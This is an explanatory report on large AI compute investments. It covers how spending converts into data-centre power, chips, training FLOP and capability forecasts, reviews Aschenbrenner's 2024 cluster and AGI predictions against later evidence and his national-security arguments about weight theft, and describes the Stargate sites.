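# Large planned AI compute investments: what they mean for capability timelines and national security

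## How spending becomes computing power and capability

Modern artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on specialised chips, which companies install by the hundred thousand in data centres. "Compute" means the computing power used to train such a system or run it for users. More compute has tended to produce more capable models, and since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, developers and their suppliers have announced many very large plans for new compute. Fortune (2025) reported that by November 2025 OpenAI alone had committed to spend roughly $1.4 trillion over several years on about 30 gigawatts of capacity. A gigawatt is one billion watts of electrical power, and the industry measures the size of data centres by how much power they can draw.

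Forecasters use planned AI compute investments to estimate when AI systems will reach particular abilities. Governments want to know who will control the compute and the technology inside it. Both need to estimate how many buildings and chips the money will buy, how much computation the chips will perform, and what capabilities that computation will produce. If they start from a headline spending figure, their estimate can be off several-fold even before they reach the last step.

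Dollar figures for AI investment count different things. Capital expenditure, or capex, is a company's spending in a given period on lasting assets such as land, buildings, power equipment and chips. Operating cost is the yearly bill for running them. A compute commitment is a stated or contracted promise to buy or rent compute over several years, and it may carry conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier labs, meaning developers of the most capable general models. They own very little of the hardware they use, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware and spending. They rent mainly from cloud companies, including "hyperscalers" such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which own very large data centres. One building full of chips can therefore appear in both Microsoft's capex and an OpenAI commitment, so adding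 the two totals would count those chips twice.

### Five stages of a plan

It helps to ask how far along a plan is.

1. Announced: a company has named a sum or a number of gigawatts, and nothing yet binds it.
2. Contracted: it has signed with a landlord, cloud company or chip supplier.
3. Financed: someone has put up the cash or the loans.
4. Under construction: crews are clearing land, raising buildings or installing equipment.
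5. Operating: the chips have power and are doing work.

Projects do not always pass through these stages in order, and a company can break ground before it has all the money. In November 2025, with annualised revenue below $9 billion, Anthropic announced its first big building plan, to invest $50 billion in American compute infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* later traced nearly $50 billion of debt raised for the buildout, much of it in early 2026.

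Compute contracts vary widely in how binding they are. Anthropic told prospective investors that it expects to spend at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners, and that about 80% of this is non-cancelable or payable regardless of usage, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. By contrast, Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity in its data centres, but either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026).

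Construction is the slowest step in turning spending into computing power. In November 2025, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, told an interviewer that an American project needs "probably about three years" from breaking ground to a working AI supercomputer, according to Fortune (2025). A lab that rents space in somebody else's building waits less. Anthropic has bought capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Delivered chips also sit idle for a while. In May 2025, the cloud company CoreWeave reported a gap of about three months between delivery and first revenue, and by late that year it reported revenue "within weeks". In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), assuming a lag of six months instead of three cuts the estimate of the world's working AI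 chips at the end of 2025 by a quarter.

Outsiders can check the last two stages using satellite images. AI chips give off so much heat that most modern sites have rows of cooling units around the buildings or on their roofs. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses the number and size of the fans in these images to estimate how much computing equipment the cooling could support. At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Most estimates are less accurate, and Epoch expects its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Permits for backup diesel generators provide a second estimate and some information about future phases, though companies change their plans, as Microsoft did when it paused work on the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025.

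### What one gigawatt costs

In the best-documented estimate, from Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* (May 2026), a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Of the $38 billion, about $26 billion buys servers and networking, and $12 billion pays for the building, land and utility works.

That estimate is for one gigawatt of IT power, the maximum draw of the computing equipment alone, excluding cooling and electrical losses. A site that draws one gigawatt in total can therefore power fewer servers, and Epoch AI estimates that it costs about $30 billion. Companies do not always say whether their gigawatt figures refer to IT power or total power.

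Epoch AI based the model on a site that uses Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell-generation chips, and takes all its power from the grid. A company that builds its own gas plant would probably pay more. Epoch AI assumed that electricity costs 8.34 cents a kilowatt-hour, that equipment runs at 71% of its maximum draw on average, and that cooling and losses add 14% to power use. On these assumptions, electricity costs roughly $0.6 billion a year, about two thirds of the operating cost. Maintenance, staff, taxes and water account for most of the rest.

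Spreading the capex over the life of the equipment and including the cost of capital brings the full cost to about $8.5 billion a year. This depends heavily on how long the IT equipment stays useful. The annual cost is about $13 billion if it lasts three years and about $7 billion if it lasts seven. Doubling the price of electricity would add only $0.6 billion.

The brokerage Bernstein used a different method and reached a similar capital cost, about $35 billion per gigawatt, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). It priced each GB200 rack at $5.9 million, of which $3.4 million is computing hardware and $2.5 million is physical infrastructure. AI chips account for 39% of the total, networking for about 13%, and mechanical and electrical systems for close to a third. Bernstein's electricity bill is higher than Epoch's, at $1.3 billion a year, because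 it assumes a price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour and, as the figure implies, a site that always runs at full power.

Companies in the industry usually give higher figures. The Decoder's *OpenAI has now signed $1 trillion worth of AI infrastructure contracts* reports that OpenAI executives have put the cost at about $50 billion per gigawatt, but it gives no breakdown. Citi analysts use the same figure to cover computing hardware, energy infrastructure and construction, according to an article reposted in Nenni's *OpenAI would have to spend over $1 trillion*. Energy infrastructure may account for part of the gap with Epoch's grid-only model, and newer chips probably account for more. Foxconn, which assembles AI servers, expects a gigawatt of Vera Rubin, the Nvidia generation after Blackwell, to cost up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at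 $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. The racks alone come to about $32 billion (3,557 racks at roughly $9.1 million each). In June 2026, Huang gave a range of $50 billion to $60 billion, and "soon" $80 billion to $100 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Nvidia sells the most expensive component, and Bernstein suspected that an earlier Nvidia figure of $50–60 billion already reflected future chips.

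Some quoted prices are several times lower than any of these. Lockwood (2026), in *GTC 2026 recap*, infers a capital outlay of $7.7 billion per gigawatt from the $3.3 billion that Microsoft spent on a 450-megawatt site for Blackwell chips. The $3.3 billion cannot include the chips, because on Bernstein's percentages the AI chips alone would cost about $6 billion. It most likely covers land, the building and some of the power and cooling equipment, so the right comparison is Epoch's $12 billion per gigawatt for construction. Developers that put up the building and leave the tenant to buy the chips will quote prices of this kind, which can seem to contradict OpenAI's $50 billion.

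### From a gigawatt to a training run

Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, which compares a chip's peak speed with that of an Nvidia H100. They measure computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it.

OpenAI has disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this into a number of chips using the power each chip needs in a data centre. An H100 takes 1,453 watts, including its share of the server and network. A GB200 chip takes 2,090 watts and counts as 2.53 H100s. OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia hardware on long contracts, so Epoch assumes that the mix of chips OpenAI added each year matches what Nvidia was selling about a quarter earlier. Epoch estimates that OpenAI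 had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, with a 90% interval from 1.25 million to 2.19 million.

A second method, based on OpenAI's reported cloud bill and the market price of renting a chip for an hour, gives 1.64 million. The agreement is reassuring, although the two methods were further apart for the end of 2024, giving 384,000 and 506,000. A larger uncertainty is whether OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts referred to IT power. Epoch thinks this is 90% likely, but if the figure covered whole facilities, the count would drop to just over a million.

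Take the central estimate, then. One gigawatt of OpenAI's mix holds about 0.9 million H100-equivalents. Suppose that all of them work on one training run, and that:

- each performs 10^15 operations a second at peak, which is roughly the H100's rating for 16-bit numbers;
- the run achieves 35% of that peak, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other (this is a different quantity from the 71% in the electricity estimate);
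- the run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds.

Multiplying these gives 0.9 × 10^6 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10^6, or about 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, took between 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A gigawatt of such computing capacity would therefore support a training run 50 to 270 times as large.

Changing only the number format can double the estimate, because chips work faster on less precise numbers. Epoch rates the H100 at 1.979 × 10^15 operations a second in 8-bit format, which it believes most frontier training runs use. At that rate, with everything else unchanged, the same gigawatt yields about 5.4 × 10^27 FLOP.

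The table shows training compute over 100 days, in units of 10^27 FLOP, for different chips and different shares of the gigawatt going to a single run. All entries use the 16-bit figure.

| Chips in one gigawatt of IT power | H100-equivalents | All on one run | Half | One tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All H100 | 0.69 million | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| OpenAI's mix, end of 2025 | 0.9 million | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
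| All GB200 | 1.21 million | 3.7 | 1.8 | 0.4 |

Chips from other designers fit on the same scale. A gigawatt of Amazon's Trainium2, which Anthropic uses heavily, comes to about 0.75 million H100-equivalents.

Dollars convert to computing power in the same way. At Epoch's $38 billion per gigawatt, a data centre with GB200 servers costs about $31,000 per H100-equivalent, including buildings. A capex budget of $100 billion would then buy 2.6 gigawatts, or some 3.2 million H100-equivalents. At $50 billion per gigawatt, the same budget buys only two gigawatts, but it may well buy more compute, because a more expensive gigawatt usually means newer chips that do more work per watt. Records for single data centres show this effect. Epoch AI's Ben Cottier and Axel Campos found that the record for IT power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while Cottier found that the record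 for computing capacity doubled every seven.

### Training, experiments and users

A lab rarely uses all its chips for one training run. Compute has three main uses: the final training runs that produce released models, earlier experiments to find out what works, and inference, which means running finished models for users.

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, according to Epoch AI's reading of documents that OpenAI showed investors that September. These figures are uncertain because they include a projection for the last quarter and Epoch's guess about how OpenAI spread its research costs over time. Epoch estimated the cost of the final training runs separately. For GPT-4.5, the largest model in the group, it assumed that 40,000 to 100,000 H100s ran for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Using the highest value for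 each input, the run cost about $1.2 billion. Epoch concluded that most of the $5 billion went to experiments and other research.

The same inputs help show which column of the table to use. OpenAI's fleet grew from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to nearly 390,000 a year later. If the fleet grew steadily, GPT-4.5 used between a fifth and a half of it during its training run.

The split of compute between research and inference varies by year and by lab. At OpenAI, the research share fell to about half in 2025, with inference taking the other half. According to Epoch AI's reading of press reports, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and training and $2.7 billion on inference that year. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's compute bill was $8.95 billion. Tom's Hardware calculates from the company's filing that serving paying customers took at most 27% of that, while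 training, research and internal use took at least 66%. Two labs with identical data centres could therefore train models of quite different sizes.

### From FLOP to capability

The belief that more training compute will bring better models rests on scaling laws. A language model learns by predicting the next fragment of text, and its "loss" measures how far off the predictions are. Researchers have found that loss falls along a smooth curve as training compute rises:

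L = E + k × C^(−a)

Here C is training compute, E is the error that no amount of training removes, and k and a are constants that researchers fit to smaller runs. The curve flattens as C grows. If a is 0.05, for example, ten times the compute removes only about 11% of the error above E, and another factor of ten removes only about 11% of what remains. A lab can use such a curve to predict the loss of a 3 × 10^27 FLOP run before paying for it, but not to predict whether the model will be able to repair a large program or plan an experiment. The curve also describes only the first phase of training, on text. Developers now use additional compute to let models practise tasks and reason at length before they answer.

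Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. OpenAI's physical compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. If, for illustration, better algorithms also cut the operations needed for the same result by two-thirds each year, its effective compute would grow twelvefold a year. Progress in algorithms itself depends on physical compute, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments on chips. One of the main disagreements among forecasters is how much a chip shortage would slow that progress.

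To connect this to useful work, many forecasters use the time horizon, a measure developed by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. It then fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time and uses it to estimate the task length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time, or 80% for a stricter version. A 50% horizon of two hours means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. It does not mean that the model works for two hours or can be trusted to do a two-hour job unsupervised.

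Predicting when AI will reach a given capability requires several judgements. A forecaster has to estimate how many of the announced gigawatts will operate by a given year, and how much of that capacity a lab will use for training and experiments. The forecast also needs a rate of algorithmic progress and an assumed link between effective compute and time horizon, which comes from past models and may not hold for future ones. The forecaster must then decide how long a time horizon the capability requires. Two forecasters who agree on which data centres will be built can therefore still predict dates that are years apart.

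Epoch AI sees no reason to expect AI progress to hit a "wall" if growth in the labs' compute slows around 2029. Even if spending stays flat, the stock of chips will keep growing for years, and each new generation of chips provides more computing power per dollar. A lab can also keep training new models with the compute it already has.

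## The 2024 forecast of a trillion-dollar cluster

In February 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was trying to raise money to expand the world's capacity to make AI chips. People familiar with the talks said the project would cost several trillion dollars. Only one of them gave the famous figure of $5 trillion to $7 trillion, according to the Journal text quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman Seeks Trillions of Dollars To Reshape Business of Chips*. A month earlier, the Journal's sources had described a goal of $8 billion to $10 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman seeking up to $7T for chip venture* (2024). Neither OpenAI nor Altman confirmed the larger sum, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman seeks $7 trillion for new AI chips*.

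Fortune (2024) reported that under the $7 trillion plan, OpenAI, investors, chipmakers and power suppliers would have joined to build chip factories. Because the plan was for chip factories, dividing the sum by $38 billion, the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre, would be meaningless. A second Fortune article (2024) put the sum at 13 times the world's chip sales in 2023. Sam Lessin, an investor and early Facebook executive, responded with a post about "absurdist capitalism", and Epoch AI later wrote that investors and chip manufacturers reacted to the plan with disbelief.

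The second report came at the end of March. The Information, a technology news site, wrote that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning a data-centre project costing up to $100 billion, including a supercomputer called Stargate that would launch in 2028, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, OpenAI plan $100 billion data-center project, media report says* (2024). (OpenAI reused the name in 2025 for a venture with other partners.) One of The Information's three anonymous sources had spoken to Altman about the project and another had seen Microsoft's cost estimates, according to Freethink's *OpenAI and Microsoft are reportedly planning a $100B supercomputer*. Stargate was to be the last of five phases over six years, according to DBTA's *Microsoft and OpenAI Reportedly Working on $100 Billion Data Center Project*. Reuters added that Microsoft would probably pay, and that the total could exceed $115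 billion, more than three times Microsoft's capital expenditure of the previous year. A Microsoft spokesperson did not comment directly on the plan.

### Aschenbrenner's clusters

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that cites both reports as signs of a much larger buildout. OpenAI had fired him that April, he says for asking outside experts to comment on a safety document, which OpenAI regarded as a leak. He launched an investment fund for artificial general intelligence (AGI) alongside the essay, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. He defines AGI as a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer.

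A cluster is a set of chips linked so that they can work on one training run. In the chapter *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, Aschenbrenner starts with the cluster that trained GPT-4, which public estimates put at about 25,000 Nvidia A100s. One H100 does the work of two to three A100s, so he converts this to 10,000 H100-equivalents. The cluster would have cost around $500 million to build, at $25,000 per H100 and with Nvidia's chips making up about half the total cost.

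He then extrapolates the historical growth of training compute, about half an order of magnitude (a factor of 3.2) a year. At that rate, the largest cluster grows tenfold every two years.

| Year | H100-equivalents | Cost to build | Power | Comparable to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (GPT-4) | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 megawatts | 10,000 homes |
| 2024 | 100,000 | Billions | 100 megawatts | 100,000 homes |
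| 2026 | 1 million | Tens of billions | 1 gigawatt | A large nuclear reactor |
| 2028 | 10 million | Hundreds of billions | 10 gigawatts | A small or medium US state |
| 2030 | 100 million | Over $1 trillion | 100 gigawatts | Over 20% of US electricity output |

Besides the growth rate, the forecast depends mainly on the assumptions that power draw stays at one kilowatt per H100-equivalent and that computing power per dollar improves by about 35% a year, so cost rises more slowly than the number of H100-equivalents. Aschenbrenner calls these figures back-of-the-envelope. He thinks AGI will probably need a cluster costing only about $100 billion, or less.

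Most AI chips will not be in the largest cluster, so he gives a separate forecast for the whole world, in which investment doubles each year. TSMC, in the last column, is the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced chips.

| Year | World AI investment in that year | AI chips shipped (H100-equivalents) | Power, as a share of US electricity | Share of TSMC's 2024 advanced output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
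| 2024 | $150 billion | 5–10 million | 1–2% | 5–10% |
| 2026 | $500 billion | Tens of millions | 5% | 25% |
| 2028 | $2 trillion | 100 million | 20% | 100% |
| 2030 | $8 trillion | Several hundred million | 100% | 400% |

On these numbers, the world would spend more in 2030 alone than Altman was reportedly trying to raise. Aschenbrenner argues that investment on this scale has precedents. Investing $1 trillion in 2027 would take about 3% of American GDP, while British private railway investment from 1841 to 1850 totaled about 40% of one year's British GDP. He expects power to be the tightest constraint and proposes using natural gas. A 100-gigawatt cluster would need about 1,200 new wells and $100 billion of power plants. He thinks a country could build these in a few years if it relaxed its permitting rules and climate commitments.

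### From orders of magnitude to AGI by 2027

Aschenbrenner forecasts capabilities in another chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*. He measures progress from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-4 (2023), then asks how much similar progress to expect by the end of 2027.

Aschenbrenner begins with physical compute. Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-2 took about 4 × 10^21 FLOP and GPT-4 between 8 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^25, an increase of three to four orders of magnitude. He considers an increase of another two orders of magnitude very likely by the end of 2027, and three plausible if someone builds a cluster costing $100 billion or more.

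Aschenbrenner next considers better algorithms. In image recognition, where researchers published most of their methods, the compute needed for a given result fell by about half an order of magnitude a year from 2012 to 2021. Epoch found a similar rate for language models, with wider error bars. Aschenbrenner expects algorithmic gains of one to three orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, with two as his best guess.

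Together these make up effective compute, which he expects to grow by three to six orders of magnitude, most likely about five. It grew by 4.5 to six from GPT-2 to GPT-4. His best guess is a little higher than the trends seem to support, since two trends of half an order of magnitude per year add up to only four orders of magnitude in four years. The trends fit his estimate better if the period starts in August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training.

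Aschenbrenner also counts gains from "unhobbling", his word for changes that let people use abilities a model already has, such as letting it reason step by step or giving it a web browser. METR, which tests AI models, found that a GPT-4 base model completed 5% of METR's tasks. With the further training it had at release, it completed 20%, and with better training, tools and supporting software, it completed nearly 40%. Aschenbrenner does not put these gains on the same scale as effective compute, but guesses that they are of similar size.

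Aschenbrenner expected three more such gains by 2027. Models would gain the background knowledge a new employee picks up in the first month, learn to operate a computer, and think for much longer. In 2024, a model could make good use of a few hundred tokens (word fragments) of reasoning, roughly what a person thinks in a few minutes. Millions of tokens would correspond to months. Extrapolating from an experiment with the board game Hex, he suggested that 10,000 times more thinking could be worth about 1,000 times more training compute.

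In the last step, he compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and reasons by analogy that another jump of the same size would lead to something like an expert who can work alone for weeks. His wording varies from "strikingly plausible" to "on course for AGI by 2027", and he says the error bars are large. Developers were running out of internet text to train on, and he saw a real chance that progress would stall if they found no substitute.

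### Sites and spending in 2026

The forecast of cluster size has held up well so far. xAI finished its first Colossus cluster, with over 100,000 H100s, in 2024. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked its successor, Colossus 2, as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts. A site of that size filled with GB200 chips would hold the equivalent of about a million H100s, almost exactly the figure in the table's 2026 row. The cost also matches, at $30 billion to $38 billion per gigawatt.

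Cottier found that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since mid-2024. That is 3.3-fold growth a year, about Aschenbrenner's rate. Pilz, Rahman and colleagues found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months from 2019 to 2025, or grew 2.5-fold a year. From one million H100-equivalents in 2026, capacity would reach about 116 million in 2030 at the faster rate and about 40 million at the slower one.

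His power figures look too high, because newer chips do more computation per watt. The record for power used by computing equipment at a single site has doubled only every ten months. If that continues, the largest site in 2030 will draw about 28 gigawatts, not the 100 he forecast. At $38 billion per gigawatt, it would still cost a little over $1 trillion, so his price forecast could turn out right with less than a third of the power. A 100-gigawatt cluster would cost $3.8 trillion at the same rate.

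It is uncertain whether anyone can build a cluster this quickly. Jensen Huang estimates that it takes three years to get from breaking ground to a working machine, so construction of a 10-gigawatt site due in 2028 should already be under way. Epoch AI criticized the forecast on these grounds, arguing that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between planning a project and using it, since a lab first needs new buildings, then new power plants, then new chip factories. If the 2025 trend continued, OpenAI's total stock of compute would be worth $1 trillion around 2030, but Epoch expected the delays to push this back to 2035. Investors also prefer to see the returns on one step before paying for the next.

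Builders can shorten the delays Epoch had in mind if they spend enough. xAI built the first Colossus in 122 days, when similar projects usually take one to two years. OpenAI's fleet more than quadrupled in 2025, with no slowdown visible yet, but this is weak evidence against Epoch's argument because the delays apply most strongly at hundreds of billions of dollars, a scale that no lab's stock of chips had reached by then. Aschenbrenner noted that spreading one training run over many sites is a way around the power problem.

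Aschenbrenner's forecast of $500 billion in worldwide AI investment for 2026 was probably too low. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta alone planned about $725 billion in capital expenditure for that year, according to Tom's Hardware. Some of that pays for things other than AI, but the total also leaves out other cloud companies, Chinese firms and governments that are buying chips.

### Bigger clusters without bigger training runs

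The forecast did worst on the size of training runs. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each GPT model had used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue that pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) finds that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year, though the exact numbers are uncertain.

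Epoch's explanation is based on how developers divide compute between pre-training, in which a model learns from text, and post-training, in which it practises tasks. Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to make post-training much more productive by teaching models to reason at length. In Epoch's round-number example, a developer that had been spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same amount of post-training.

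OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments and more practice tasks. OpenAI was short of time because Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer he believes OpenAI saw GPT-4.5 as a disaster because it coded worse than a smaller Anthropic model.

GPT-5 was part of a wider pattern. Epoch AI found that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Aschenbrenner's trend would have taken them to about 18 times GPT-4's compute. The largest runs kept growing, by about five times a year, but they did not produce the best models. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, used more than three times GPT-4's compute and did not clearly beat its rivals.

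The size of the largest data centre gives forecasters only an upper limit on the size of the next training run, because experiments and users also need chips. Epoch estimated that OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, even as its final training run shrank.

AI was still improving, since GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks. Aschenbrenner was wrong about the physical compute behind the best models, but he had predicted, three months before the methods appeared, that teaching models to think for longer would bring large gains. A defender can fairly say that one part of his forecast made up for another. But a critic can answer that a forecast with three loosely measured parts is hard to refute, because an unexpected gain in one part can always offset a shortfall elsewhere.

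The compute savings may also have been temporary. Post-training could grow very quickly because it started at about 1% of total training compute. Once it is as large as pre-training, tripling it roughly doubles the total. Epoch therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but labs rarely disclose training compute, so outsiders will have to estimate it to check Epoch's forecast.

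### How close AGI looks in 2026

Aschenbrenner's forecast is for the end of 2027, so nobody can check it yet. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, supports his rate of progress. It multiplies yearly hardware improvement of 1.5 times, investment growth of 2.5 times and algorithmic gains of three times, then rounds the result down to ten times a year, which matches his one order of magnitude. But the paper's figure describes all the hardware in use, which can grow much faster than the compute used for a single training run, as GPT-5 showed.

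They also list what AI systems had done by 2026. One run converted a 500,000-line software project to another programming language in under two weeks. Others produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs that a computer can check, or found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system and drafted fixes for them. These systems are far more capable than the models of 2024 and close to the worker Aschenbrenner described, who completes a large project independently. However, most of these tasks have an answer that software can test, while an AI researcher must also choose which questions to study and judge results that no test can settle.

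In *AI Timelines and National Security* (August 2024), Kannegieter objected that the claim of imminent AGI rests on assumptions that need much more scrutiny. The shakiest assumption is the one linking effective compute to ability. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether ability rises in proportion to effective compute or whether each equal gain takes a larger multiple of compute than the last, and comparing models with schoolchildren cannot settle the question. Aschenbrenner's answer to such doubts is that sceptics repeatedly named things deep learning would never do, and models then did them.

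Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) take a position in between in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for RAND, a policy research organisation. Language models wrote most of the first draft, and human researchers directed and checked the work. The researchers accept that trends in compute and investment help predict the future, but almost no AGI forecasts have come due, so nobody knows how well the forecasting methods work. As of early 2026, forecasts based on compute centred on the 2030s, while some credible forecasters, including heads of frontier labs, expected AGI within one to four years. The report names two events that should make planners with longer timelines reconsider: AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, and AI automating more than half of AI research.

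### Friendly soil and stolen secrets

Aschenbrenner also argues that if the clusters being planned in 2024 would one day train and run AGI, their location mattered for national security. Governments in the Middle East were offering plentiful power and money. He warns that a host government with physical access could more easily steal a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model. It could also seize the site once the AGI race grew intense, or use the threat of doing so to get its way. He therefore wants the data centres built in America or close democratic allies, and considers this more urgent than moving chip factories there. He compares making chips abroad to having uranium deposits abroad, and putting the AGI data centre abroad to storing nuclear weapons there.

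Companies have not fully followed this advice. OpenAI and its partners have since planned a large site in Abu Dhabi, Stargate UAE.

Building a data centre in Texas does little to protect its contents if a spy can copy them over a network, and Aschenbrenner thought the labs were easy targets. Situational Awareness distinguishes the theft of model weights from the theft of "algorithmic secrets", the methods for building the next model. Stolen weights matter most once a model can automate AI research, because a rival could then use the stolen model to catch up within months. The methods matter earlier, and he estimated that they could be worth having 10 to 100 times as much compute and that thousands of people had access to them with almost no vetting. As evidence of weak security, he cited the arrest of a Chinese national accused of taking AI code from Google, and Google DeepMind's admission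 that its protection was at level 0 on a scale where resisting the most capable states requires level 4.

He believed that the labs could stop ordinary industrial espionage if they copied the habits of secretive trading firms, but that they could not stop a determined state. A security expert he consulted thought that even if the labs ran a crash security programme, China could probably steal the weights if it made stealing them its top priority. Only a government can compel intensive vetting or threaten leakers with prison, so he concluded that AGI would have to become something close to a government project. However, companies own 80% of the AI supercomputers in the dataset of Pilz and colleagues, and governments' share has fallen.

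His most specific prediction was that American labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, by mid-2026 at the latest. This is very hard to check because a successful theft may never become public, and a Chinese lab that catches up may have found the same method independently or read it in a published paper. Theft cases that have reached court show that people try, but not how much of China's progress came from stolen work.

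Another problem with the security argument is that forecasts can shape what they predict, which Sarma and colleagues list among the limits of AGI forecasting. This problem mostly doesn't affect the forecast of cluster sizes. But if American officials treat AI as a race for military dominance, Chinese officials have more reason to do the same, and both have less reason to slow down for safety. Aschenbrenner would reply that China will recognise the stakes anyway, and that a secure lead of one or two years would give American labs time to make their systems safe, whereas a lead of one or two months would not. That reply assumes a lab with a two-year lead would use it to work on safety rather than to go faster.

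## Stargate: what was announced and what was built

Aschenbrenner wanted the largest AI data centres to be built in the United States. In January 2025, OpenAI, the Japanese investment company SoftBank and the software and cloud company Oracle announced a new company to build some of them, the Stargate Project. It "intends to invest $500 billion over the next four years" in American data centres for OpenAI, according to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project*. SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment fund MGX agreed to provide the first equity. SoftBank became responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations.

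It is not known how much money Stargate had when it was announced. OpenAI promised to begin deploying $100 billion "immediately". It named the funders but did not say how much each would contribute. Masayoshi Son, SoftBank's chief executive, described $100 billion as the start and $500 billion as a goal, according to Fortune (2025). Analysts made the same distinction in S&P Global's *SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX commit to $100B for Stargate AI infrastructure* (2025).

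Construction had started months before the announcement. DatacenterDynamics wrote on launch day that the first Stargate site was probably Oracle's existing project in Abilene, Texas, leased from the developer Crusoe. Workers had begun clearing land there in May 2024, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*.

### Sites and contracts

In July 2025, OpenAI and Oracle agreed to develop another 4.5 gigawatts in the United States. OpenAI will pay Oracle $30 billion a year, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI Turns to Oracle for Compute*. That payment is rent for finished computing capacity, so it can't be compared with the $500 billion. The rent comes to $6.7 billion per gigawatt per year, less than the $8.5 billion that Epoch AI estimates a gigawatt of IT power costs its owner. The most likely explanation is that the 4.5 gigawatts include cooling and electrical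 losses. If about 3.2 gigawatts reach the computers, the rent is $9.3 billion per gigawatt and Oracle makes a small profit.

OpenAI announced five more sites in September 2025. They brought the planned total to nearly 7 gigawatts and the estimated investment to over $400 billion, according to Data Center Frontier's *Scaling Stargate*. A site in Michigan followed. The table, from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), shows the seven sites as of April 2026 and the total power of each.

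| Site | Developer | Planned gigawatts | Construction began | Projected completion | Power source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe | 1.2 | Q2 2024 | Q3 2026 | On-site gas and grid |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | 2.0 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2028 | On-site gas |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK | 2.2 | Q4 2025 | Q4 2028 | On-site gas |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | 1.2 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2028 | On-site, type unknown |
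| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | 1.3 | Q1 2026 | Q4 2028 | Grid |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | 1.4 | Q4 2025 | Q4 2028 | Grid |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank and Foxconn | Under 0.3 | Q4 2025 | Unknown | Probably grid |

Together these sites would hold about 20 million H100-equivalents, as much AI compute as the world had at the end of 2025. Five of the seven are projected to be finished in the last quarter of 2028, just before the four years run out, which leaves little room for delay.

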